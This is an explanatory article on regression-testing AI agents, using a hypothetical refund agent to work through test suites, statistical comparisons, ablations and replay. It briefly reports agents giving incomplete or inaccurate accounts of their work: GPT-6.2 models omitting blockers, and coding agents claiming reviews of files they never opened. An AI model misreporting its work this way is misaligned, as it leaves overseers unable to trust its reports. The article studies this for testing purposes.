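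The step to v0.3.0 is harder to classify because the success rate rose by seven percentage points while token use more than doubled. If the gain is real, each additional repair took about 4.9 million tokens, compared with about one million for the average repair before. Only some users would accept that tradeoff, and there is no sign that the developers knew they were asking users to make it.

The project's automated checks missed both of these increases and every other decline the researchers documented. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none runs the agent on representative programming tasks or sets a limit on tokens and tool calls. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the developers know such tests would be useful but find them too expensive to run at the pace of their releases.

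Worse results were most often associated with changes to the harness code that translates requests for the model and the code that decides how much of the conversation to send to it. These are correlations across 35 releases, each of which changed many things at once, so a team could use them to decide where to look first but not to approve a change without testing it.

The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of work. A stronger model might handle longer instructions better. The ten-minute limit may also have counted against later releases, since an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time. Much of the developers' work had other aims. Version 0.3.0, for instance, added support for other languages, which was unlikely to help with repairs to Python programs. The flat success rate therefore doesn't show that their work was wasted.

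Some figures for single releases also conflict. Ben Sghaier and colleagues put the increase in v0.1.5 at 52% in their results and 139% in their discussion, and they give success rates of both 27% and 32.5% for v0.5.0. The long-term rise in token use is better supported than the size of any single increase.

### A better model that breaks a workaround

Suppose the shop's old model wrote amounts in cents, so it entered 4000 to refund the $40 kettle. To correct this, the builders made the harness divide every amount by 100. A year later they switch to a new model, which follows the tool's definition and enters 40. The harness still divides by 100, so the customer gets 40 cents.

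The new model is better than the old one at the thing that went wrong, but the agent is much worse because the new model is running inside the old harness. The builders should therefore remove the division and test again before they conclude anything about the model. If they went back to the old model, they would keep the workaround and lose whatever else the new one does better.

Workarounds written into the instructions for an old model can cause subtler trouble with a new one. If the old model often skipped the policy lookup, the builders may have written "ALWAYS read the policy before you reply." A new model that follows instructions more closely may then read the policy before it replies to "thanks, bye", and the shop pays for a lookup it doesn't need. It helps to record the fault each workaround was meant to fix, and to keep a task that reproduces it. When a new model arrives, the builders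 can remove the workarounds one at a time and see which tasks still fail.

Anthropic says that teams with evaluations can adapt their instructions to a new model and upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in customers upgrading quickly, but the kettle example gives its argument some support, because a single run of the task would reveal the missing $39.60.

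### The same work with less said about what went wrong

An agent can also become less forthcoming while its success rate stays the same. According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception".

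The same change could happen at the shop. A customer attaches a photograph of her cracked lid, but the file won't open. Version 11 refunds the $40 and adds a note that it couldn't view the photograph. Version 12 refunds the $40 without a note. The refunds table is the same in both cases, so the program that checks it passes both versions. But the staff used those notes to decide which refunds to review, and now they can't tell this refund from one where the agent saw the damage. The change to the agent removed something they relied on, so it is a regression regardless of the success rate.

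Research on coding agents suggests how much such notes can matter. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with the transcript. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they touched every file. They probably missed the defects because they skipped files, but the misleading reports also left the user unaware that the review needed to be repeated.

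The shop has to test for this kind of loss deliberately. It can write tasks that contain an obstacle, such as a damaged photograph or a policy page that won't load, and have a grader check whether the agent mentions the obstacle.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The regression may therefore be small in Codex and larger for a company that runs the same model in a harness without those instructions. That company can use OpenAI's results to decide what to test in its own agent.

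### New abilities and old ones

The shop now wants its agent to handle exchanges as well as refunds. The builders write 40 exchange tasks, and the agent passes 8 of them. It also passes 59 of their 60 refund tasks. After a month of work, the agent passes 24 exchange tasks and 53 refund tasks. If the builders score all 100 tasks as one suite, the pass rate rises from 67% to 77%, and they might not notice that the agent passes about a tenth fewer refund tasks, even though customers already depend on it for refunds.

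Anthropic recommends keeping capability and regression suites separate. A capability suite measures what the agent can do well. It should start with a low pass rate, so that the builders have something to improve. A regression suite tests whether the agent still handles everything it used to. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so that a drop suggests something has broken. Descript, the video-editing company, regularly runs a separate suite for each purpose.

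Once the agent is in use and passes most of the exchange tasks, Anthropic would let them "graduate" from the capability suite to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously to check that the agent can still reliably do what it once could barely do. The capability suite then needs harder tasks, since an agent that already passes everything in it can't show any improvement.

If the team moves every task that the agent passes in ten out of ten trials into the regression suite, it may include tasks that the agent doesn't pass reliably. A task with a true success rate of 80% has about a one in nine chance of getting in, and it will then fail about one trial in five even though nobody has changed anything. Running a second set of ten trials before moving a task would keep out most of these.

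Some tasks never become reliable enough to move from the capability suite to the regression suite. If the agent passes a difficult exchange 60% of the time, a single failure doesn't show a regression, but a fall to 30% would hurt the customers who ask for such exchanges. The builders should therefore also compare versions on the capability suite, using success rates over several trials.

A task may also need to change after it has moved. When the shop shortens its return window to 14 days, the agent should refuse a refund it would previously have given to a customer who writes on day 20. An agent that reads the new policy correctly would fail the old task, which would look like a regression. The team should correct the task and rerun the reference version on it with the new policy before comparing the two versions.

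## Telling a regression from chance

Suppose the old version of the refund agent passes 160 of 200 tasks (80%) and the new version passes 154 (77%). The change may have made the agent worse, or the new version may have had an unlucky run. To tell which is more likely, the builders need to know how much the score varies between runs of the same version.

### How far scores move on their own

Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature setting on SWE-bench Verified, running each ten times for 60,000 trials in all. Although nothing changed between a combination's runs, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent using Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran it once before an edit and once after could have seen a five-point gain or loss even if the edit had no effect.

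Half of the combinations used temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Their scores varied about as much as the others, and sometimes more. Rounding errors in a model's arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny error can make two runs pick different tokens when the top two are almost equally probable. The runs then continue from different text. For an agent using DeepSWE-preview, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the usual temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. Temperature 0 also cut that agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

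Newer models still vary from run to run. *SWE-Touch* (2026) ran nine of them three times each on tasks from the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 1.8 points. The other models' standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

These are averages over many tasks, and a single task can vary far more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by how often the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst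 pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

In the study, a larger model produced an average improvement of 0.0091 over about 150 runs of each model. That is seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet someone who ran each model only once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

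Three attempts were too few to show which agent was better, but keeping the best rule-abiding result of the three reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. A developer who needs one good program can therefore stop after a few runs, but choosing an agent for the next year takes many more.

### Differences that come from the test machines

More runs reduce random variation, but they don't correct for testing the two versions under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task's container, the sealed environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes above that amount.

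Anthropic then ran the same model and harness on the same tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. As the limits loosened, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway, so the success rate barely changed. Beyond that, the looser limits made the test easier, because agents began to solve tasks by methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

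The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it did not measure this. It advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the two setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

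A refund agent's payment tool may time out when the test server is busy. If the shop tests the old version on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday morning, the new version may fail more often because of server load, and running each version a hundred times won't remove that difference. The builders should run both versions on the same machines over the same hours.

### Standard error and confidence interval

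With that settled, they can ask how precise the two scores are. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have if the builders repeated the whole test many times, each time with new tasks of the same kind. For a success rate *p* on n tasks, each run once, it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / n)

The standard error for the old version is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured success rate, which here gives 74.5% to 85.5%. If the builders repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind.

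The new version's standard error is 3.0 points. If the two versions had been tested on different sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 3.0²), or 4.1 points, and the interval would run from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5. Much of that uncertainty comes from the possibility that one set was harder.

### Comparing the same tasks pair by pair

The builders can remove that possibility by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results one task at a time:

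| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The comparison depends only on the 22 tasks that one version passes and the other fails, because the 146 that both pass and the 32 that both fail don't favor either version. If neither version were better, each of the 22 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The exact paired test, a form of McNemar's test, gives the probability that 22 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8 in either direction, which is about 29% (*p* ≈ 0.29). By the usual standard of 5%, the builders would need at least 17 losses among the 22 to call the drop significant.

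The *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the two versions were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

To find out how large the true change could be, the builders need the interval. With b losses and c gains, the standard error of the paired difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(22 − 36/200) / 200 = 2.3 percentage points

The 95% interval around the observed drop of three points therefore runs from −7.6 to +1.6 points. It is a little over half as wide as the interval for two separate sets of tasks, and the builders ran no extra trials to get it.

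Some of the 22 flips would probably have occurred without any change to the agent. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each release of Qwen Code twice, the two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, more than the 11% that flipped here. The refund agent may be more consistent than Qwen Code, but the builders still can't assume that the new instruction caused all 14 losses.

The calculation also treats the 200 tasks as independent. If 40 of them are rewordings of the kettle request, one misunderstanding may make the agent fail all 40, and the uncertainty is larger than the calculated value. The builders should then average the results within each family of rewordings and count each family as one task.

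### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

The interval from −7.6 to +1.6 contains zero, so the test has not shown that the new version is worse. But the interval also contains a loss of seven points, which would be a serious regression. The lack of a significant drop is therefore not enough reason to release the new version, because it doesn't show that the new version is about as good as the old one.

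To show that, the team needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it has agreed in advance to tolerate. If the margin is two points, the new version meets it only if the whole interval lies above −2. The lower end is −7.6, far below that. Some statisticians would use a one-sided 95% limit here, because the team is only checking for a loss. That limit is −6.8, which is also too low.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) separates three rules that teams easily confuse. Applied to the refund agent with a margin of two points, they give different answers:

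| Rule | What must be no worse than −2 points | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The observed change | −3.0 | Don't release |
| No detected harm | The upper end of the interval | +1.6 | Release |
| Non-inferiority | The lower end of the interval | −7.6 | Don't release |

The no-detected-harm rule is dangerous because a less precise test makes it easier to pass. A suite of ten tasks produces such a wide interval that almost any agent would pass. In the paper's example, an update truly lowers the score by 20 points, the team tolerates a loss of 5, and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this update about 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

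The stricter rule blocks many harmless changes when the suite is small. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a guard that can reject an agent's actions, set a margin of ten points in advance and compared six variants on 15 tasks. Four variants failed only because the interval was wider than the margin. Two variants with the same configuration of the model Haiku moved the score by 13 points in opposite directions. The paper concludes that 15 tasks can't settle the question, and doesn't present the failures as evidence of harm. It counts 15 independent units, not 90, because all six variants ran the same 15 tasks.

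The margin should depend on how much a regression would cost. If two more ordinary cases in every hundred ended in a wrong refund, at $60 each, the shop would lose another $12,000 a month on its 10,000 cases. If the agent handed those cases to staff instead, the extra cost would be $1,000 a month. A two-point margin could be reasonable for handovers but too risky for wrong refunds, so the team may want a separate margin for each.

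### How many runs a comparison needs

The builders can work out before testing whether they have any chance of getting a useful answer. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of complete runs of a suite that each version needs:

N ≥ 2 × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / Δ)² × σ²

Here Δ is the difference the team wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the score across identical runs, both in percentage points. The value *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value *z*₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ and is 0.84 for 80%. The formula has a factor of 2 because both scores are uncertain.

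In their experiments, σ was typically 1.5 points. To detect a difference of two points, a team needs 2 × (2.80/2)² × 1.5² = 8.8 runs of each version, which rounds up to 9. Halving the difference to one point quadruples the requirement to 35.3 runs, which rounds up to 36. At 500 tasks per run, 36 runs of each of the two versions come to 36,000 trials.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find an evaluation's resolution, which is the smallest true difference it can reliably tell from noise. If the shop runs its 200 tasks once with each version, and 11% of them flip by chance alone, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points. The resolution is 2.80 times that, or about 6.6 points. The shop could therefore miss a real three-point drop most of the time, so a clean result would not rule one out.

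The same formula covers non-inferiority if Δ is the margin and the two versions are truly equal. For the shop, σ would be about 1.7 points, and a two-point margin would require 11 runs of each version. Those runs would total 4,400 attempts and cost $2,200 at $0.50 per attempt. If the new version is one point worse, it is only one point from the margin, so the shop would need about four times as many runs to show that the loss is tolerable.

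Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use nearly the same formula, with 2 × 2.80² rounded up to 16. To detect the differences they observed between agents using the same model, a team would need between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. Confirming the benefit of the larger model would take 21. They caution that they chose these differences after seeing the data, so the true differences are probably smaller. A team planning a comparison should base its calculation on the smallest difference that would change its decision.

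### More tasks or more runs

A team that can run 1,000 attempts per version can try 200 tasks five times each or 1,000 tasks once each. The better choice depends on whether the team wants to measure how good the agent is or detect whether a change made it worse.

A score varies because some tasks are harder than others and because the agent doesn't always do the same thing on the same task. More tasks reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but more runs reduce only the second. In a paired comparison, however, the difficulty of the tasks has already dropped out. If the change affects all tasks about equally, the standard errors for the refund agent are:

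| Tests of each version | One version's score | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once each | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 tasks, five times each | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |

Repeating the tasks is as good as writing 800 new ones for detecting whether the agent got worse, though it barely improves the shop's estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Since repeating tasks takes much less work than writing them, the builders should usually repeat the ones they have.

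This advantage shrinks when a change hurts only some customers. Suppose the new instruction lowers the success rate by 30 points on gift cases, which are a tenth of the suite, and changes nothing else. The average loss is three points, but it would be larger or smaller if the suite contained more or fewer gift cases. This leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 points, which the builders can't reduce by repeating the same 200 tasks. If the suite contains no gift cases, repeating it will never reveal the loss.

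### The Qwen Code releases again

The same arithmetic changes how much one can conclude from the success rates of the 35 Qwen Code releases, which ranged from 23% to 39%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that chance doesn't explain the variation between releases, because the two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks and a statistical test found no difference between the first and second runs.

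That test shows only that neither set of runs was systematically better. Two equally noisy sets would also pass it. The agreement rate is more informative because it can be used to estimate the noise. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single result. A disagreement rate of 12.3% therefore gives an average variance of 0.0615 per task. For one run of 50 tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.0615/50), or 3.5 percentage points. Averaging two runs reduces it to 2.5 points.

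With that much noise, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about ten points. The observed range was 16 points, so much of it could be noise, but probably not all. The top release, v0.0.14, scored 8.5 points above the average of 30.5%, or 3.4 standard deviations. If all the releases were equally good, only about one such study in a hundred would produce a score that high, so v0.0.14 may well have been better than the rest.

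Changes from one release to the next are much less certain. From v0.2.3 to v0.3.0 the score rose from 26% to 33%, and the 95% interval for that gain runs from almost nothing to about 14 points. On its own, the gain is barely significant. But 35 releases give 34 such changes, and we would expect one or two to look significant even if the agent had not really improved or worsened.

To detect a five-point difference between two particular releases, the researchers would have needed eight runs of each instead of two. A two-point difference would have required 49 runs of each. The long-term rise in token use, however, is far too strong to be chance.

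### False alarms from watching many measures

The more measures a team tests, the more likely a harmless change is to set off a false alarm. With one measure tested at the 5% level, the chance is 1 in 20. With 20 measures, such as success on each kind of request, cost, length and politeness, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the measures are independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the chance is lower, but still higher than with one measure.

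The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 measures must reach *p* < 0.0025. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

In the earlier comparison, the new version lost seven gift cases and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, all seven changes would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, so *p* ≈ 0.016. Because the team was watching four kinds of request, Holm's method requires the smallest *p*-value to be at or below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The result narrowly misses that threshold, but the builders shouldn't dismiss it, because the transcripts showed a plausible cause and more data would cost only $100. For that, they can run the 20 gift tasks five more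 times with each version and test this one question on the new results alone.

Corrections of this kind protect against false alarms, so a team should be careful about using them where a missed regression is the greater danger. *Certifying Model Upgrades* points out that they widen the intervals, which makes the no-detected-harm rule even easier to pass. A team that releases only if every slice passes its own non-inferiority test doesn't need the correction, because a harmful version would still have to pass the test for the slice it harms. But requiring every slice to pass also blocks more good versions. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41% of the time.

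### Tests that may stop early

With an ordinary test, checking results as they come in and stopping once the answer seems clear also causes false alarms. A team that checks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Sequential tests set stricter limits from the start, so the team can check after every trial.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the best-known of these, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. Suppose a team wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. The team keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success lowers the total by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, because a success is slightly more likely from the better agent. Each failure raises it by ln 2, or 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely from the worse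 agent. The agent passes if the total reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. These limits keep the risk of failing the better agent at about 5% and the risk of passing the worse one at about 10%.

An agent that never fails passes after 20 trials, and one that always fails is rejected after five. An agent with a true success rate of 90% needs about 54 trials on average. The test therefore saves the most trials when an agent clearly passes or clearly fails.

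AgentAssay also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the threshold is 85%, the interval extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 trials but becomes a pass after 200. A team that reported the drop from 160 to 154 this way would at least not take a lack of evidence as a sign that the agent hadn't regressed.

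In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models and three kinds of work, the sequential test needed 22 trials, compared with 100 for a fixed test. But the agents succeeded in every trial, so the test always stopped at the earliest possible point, and the experiments don't show how well it detects a regression. Bhardwaj also reports an 86% detection rate for changes in behavior, using a second technique that compares patterns in the agents' transcripts, such as the number of tokens and steps, though an agent can behave differently without getting worse. Bhardwaj was still preparing tests with deliberately introduced regressions.

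*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) presents a different sequential test, which uses paired results and is designed for agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions and must decide whether to keep each edit. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It ignores tasks on which the old and new versions get the same result. The stake grows by half whenever only the new version succeeds and shrinks by half whenever only the old version succeeds. The agent adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. If the edit doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter when the test stops.

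ZayxShawn compared this rule, PACE, with the common practice of keeping any edit that raises the score, using small Qwen2.5 models and 40 test questions, mostly school mathematics. In one experiment, a single edit brought a large, known improvement. The common practice found it but also kept other edits, and 30% to 42% of the edits it kept did not really help. PACE kept only the good edit and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, the common practice still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, while PACE adopted almost none.

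In the first experiment, a paired test with a fixed number of questions also kept only the good edit. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring real evidence, and early stopping mainly saved evaluations. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries hundreds of useless edits can still adopt several. PACE also misses small improvements. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average.

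To look for a regression, the shop can reverse the bets, so that the stake grows with each loss and shrinks with each gain. After the 14 losses and 8 gains, the stake would be 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁸, or 1.14, barely more than at the start. Running more tasks would help only slowly. With bets of half the stake, the stake grows in the long run only if losses make up more than 63% of the flips, and here they make up 64%. If the builders bet a quarter of the stake each time instead, the stake would reach 20 after about 80 flips, or some 730 tasks, at the same proportion of losses. They have to choose the size of the bet before they start, and should base it on the smallest regression they want to catch.

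Early stopping can also help a team choosing among many models. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, describe an unrelated method, also called PACE, that drops models once the evidence against them is strong enough. It picked the top five of 15 models with 41% to 47% fewer questions than a rival sequential method. Like the other sequential tests, it shortens testing most when the candidates differ clearly. Detecting that a refund agent has become one point worse will still take thousands of trials.

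## Running a regression test

Version 12 of the shop's refund agent introduced shorter replies, and since then the agent has often failed to find gift orders. The shop has been sending gift cases to staff. To return these cases to the agent, the builders propose version 13, which adds one line to the instructions telling the agent to ask what the item is, who bought it and when if there is no order number. They need to test whether the line works and whether it harms anything else.

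### From proposal to verdict

Before running the test, the builders write down the results they expect and the limits they will accept. The success rate on gift tasks should rise from 45% to at least 80%, its level before the agent began writing short replies. Success rates on other kinds of request may fall by no more than an agreed margin. The agent must not reveal people's orders to strangers more often than it does now. These limits also determine how many trials the test needs.

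Next they freeze the reference version, which is the one customers use today. They store the tasks, the graders and everything that affects the agent's behavior: the exact model name and settings, the instructions, the tool definitions, the harness code and the returns policy. Storing only the instructions isn't enough, because a colleague may update the harness the same afternoon.

Small differences between a test version and the public one can hide a fault. In spring 2026, Anthropic released a Claude Code update with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't notice it. The company has since said more of its staff will use the exact public build.

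A team that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. If it tolerates a two-point loss each time, the score could fall 20 points over ten releases without a single failed test. The builders therefore also keep the launch version and run it every few months for as long as the provider offers its model.

Version 13 differs from version 12 by one line. When someone suggests correcting a tool description at the same time, the builders save that for a later version, because otherwise they couldn't tell which edit caused a gain or loss.

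Every trial starts from a clean environment, with a fresh copy of the database, an empty agent memory, no leftover files and a payment tool connected to a test account. The builders also reset the date. The customer with the cracked lid received her kettle nine days ago, and if the test used the real calendar, her order would fall outside the 30-day window within a month and the correct answer would change. Anthropic adds that trials that share a limited resource, such as computer memory, can all fail together because of it. A team that counted these as separate failures would think the agent had got much worse.

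A test can start in a clean environment and still continue an earlier conversation. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed, so a suite of new conversations would never have triggered it. The shop should include some tasks in which a customer who wrote yesterday returns to the same conversation.

The builders run each version five times on each of the 200 tasks, alternating between versions so that a slow server affects both. The 2,000 trials cost $1,000.

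| Kind of task | Trials of each version | Version 12 passes | Version 13 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 400 | 380 (95%) | 379 (95%) |
| Late returns | 300 | 270 (90%) | 271 (90%) |
| Gifts without an order number | 100 | 45 (45%) | 83 (83%) |
| Questions about other people's orders | 200 | 185 (93%) | 169 (85%) |

The average has risen from 88% to 90%, and the agent can now handle gifts. But it does worse on questions about other people's orders. A task-by-task comparison shows that the whole loss comes from four of those 40 tasks, in which the caller has no order number. Version 12 passed all 20 of its trials on these four tasks, and version 13 passed only four trials.

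The builders then read the transcripts of tasks whose results changed, including the gains, because a grader can pass an attempt for the wrong reason. In one of the four failing tasks, a woman asks whether her sister's parcel has arrived. Version 12 asks for the order number and stops when she doesn't have it. Version 13 asks who placed the order and when, but not what the item is, although the new line includes that question. It then finds the order and tells her what her sister bought.

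They reject version 13 because they had agreed in advance not to accept more leaks in exchange for improvements elsewhere. They record both versions, along with the versions of the tasks and graders, the result of every trial, the decision and the reason for it. Zhou values such records as evidence of why a regulated company accepted an update or went back to the old version. At the shop, the record could also stop someone from proposing the same line again in six months.

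### Removing one part at a time

The builders suspect that the older instruction to keep replies short makes the agent skip the question about the item. They can check with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the agent and run the same tasks again. They remove the short-reply line from both versions and count the leaks in 200 trials of each:

| | Without the gift line | With the gift line |
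|---|---|---|
| Without the short-reply line | 0 | 1 |
| With the short-reply line | 0 (version 12) | 16 (version 13) |

Neither line does much harm alone, but when both are present, the agent squeezes three questions into one short sentence and drops the item. Removing either line prevents nearly all the leaks, so a builder who had tried removing only one would have blamed that line.

The builders decide to keep both lines and change the lookup tool. It will now find an order without a number only if the person asking names the item, which a gift's recipient can do and a curious sister usually can't. This is version 14, and it has to go through the whole comparison again.

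Testing every combination of lines soon becomes impractical. For instructions with 30 lines, removing each line in turn takes 30 extra versions, and removing each pair takes another 435. It makes more sense to test a pair only where a transcript suggests that the two lines affect each other.

An ablation can reveal a loss only if some task measures it. In spring 2026, a line in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, made Claude Code worse. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Anthropic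 blames the line in combination with other changes to the prompt, and now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Removing a tool is harder to interpret than removing a line, because the agent may also have used the tool to get information about its environment. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about business data by writing database queries. One of its tools translates business terms into a query, and that query is the only place where the agent can see the real names of the database's tables and columns.

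In one setting, with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing the translator lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). A team might conclude that the tool hardly matters. Khoeurn and colleagues then tested another version, in which they replaced the translator with a simple lookup that gave the agent the names but wrote no queries. This splits the effect into two parts:

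full agent − no tool = (full agent − lookup only) + (lookup only − no tool)

6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9

Seeing the names raised the success rate by 24.9 points, while having the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3 points. The lookup did better than the translator in all eight settings, and significantly better in six. Replacing the names in one set of databases with meaningless codes, which the agent could not guess, reduced Gemini's success rate without the tool from 76.8% to 22.2%. With those codes in place, an ordinary ablation would make the translator look indispensable, although the lookup still did better.

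The refund agent could have a similar tool that calculates the refund and displays the policy clause it used. If the agent can't see the clause anywhere else, removing the tool would also hide the clause. The builders should therefore test a version that can read the clause but has to calculate the refund itself.

### What to run on every change, every day and before a release

The builders may edit something several times a day, and they can't spend $1,000 and several hours each time. They can run cheap tests on every change and save the full comparison for versions they intend to release:

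| When | What runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Tests of the tools and harness, with prewritten or recorded model replies | Almost nothing; no model calls |
| Daily, and after any change to the instructions or model | 50 tasks with the real model, once each | $25 |
| Before a release | All 200 tasks, five times each, on both versions | $1,000 |

Kohl and colleagues recommend the test pyramid, borrowed from ordinary software development. Developers first test small functions, then how they work together, and finally the whole system. Each layer has to pass before the next one runs, so a broken payment tool stops the tests before the shop has paid for any model calls.

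Block's *testing pyramid for ai agents* applies the same idea. The tests at the base use a mock model. In the middle layer, Block records real sessions with outside tools once and plays them back in later tests, because live calls would make the tests unstable and invented responses would hide how the tools really behave. But the recordings go out of date. If the shop's payment processor renames a field, a test that plays back last month's session will still pass.

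None of these tests would have caught the leak in version 13, because it came from how the model responded to a new instruction. Changes of that kind need to be tested with the real model. Zhou proposes a small, fixed suite of tests covering core workflows and past failures. It would run automatically after a change to the model, instructions or search ranking, or a major update to the documents the system reads. Graders would check the new answers for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks and changes in bias, but wouldn't require them to match the old answers word for word.

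The shop should run the daily subset even when nobody has edited anything, since the provider or an outside tool may have changed. At the rate of chance flips assumed earlier, one day's 50 trials can reliably reveal only drops of about 13 percentage points or more. Comparing a week's trials with the previous week's can reveal a drop of about five points.

Developers of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, label each test as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails, according to its *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*. They should give a new test the "always" label only after nightly runs have supplied data on it. The shop could let a single failure block a change only if the task has that label, and judge the other tasks by their success rates over several days.

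### Replaying a recorded failure

When an agent makes an expensive mistake, its builders want a test that reproduces it. A fresh trial often won't, because the model may take different steps. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records an agent's run and replays chosen parts of it. In one of the paper's six example incidents, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. At the shop, the same mistake would refund the customer $4,127 for the kettle in order 4127.

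Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. In a full replay, every step returns its recorded output. The run repeats exactly and needs no model calls, but it tests only the harness code that connects the steps. In a cut-point replay, developers choose some steps to run again with new code, while the others still return their recorded outputs.

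Suppose the builders respond to the $4,127 refund by adding a $500 cap to the payment tool. To test it, they replay the incident using the model's recorded first reply, which requests $4,127. The payment tool runs live with the new code, and the test passes if the tool rejects the request. A test that used prewritten responses for everything, including the tool's output, would show a payment of $4,127 whether or not the cap existed.

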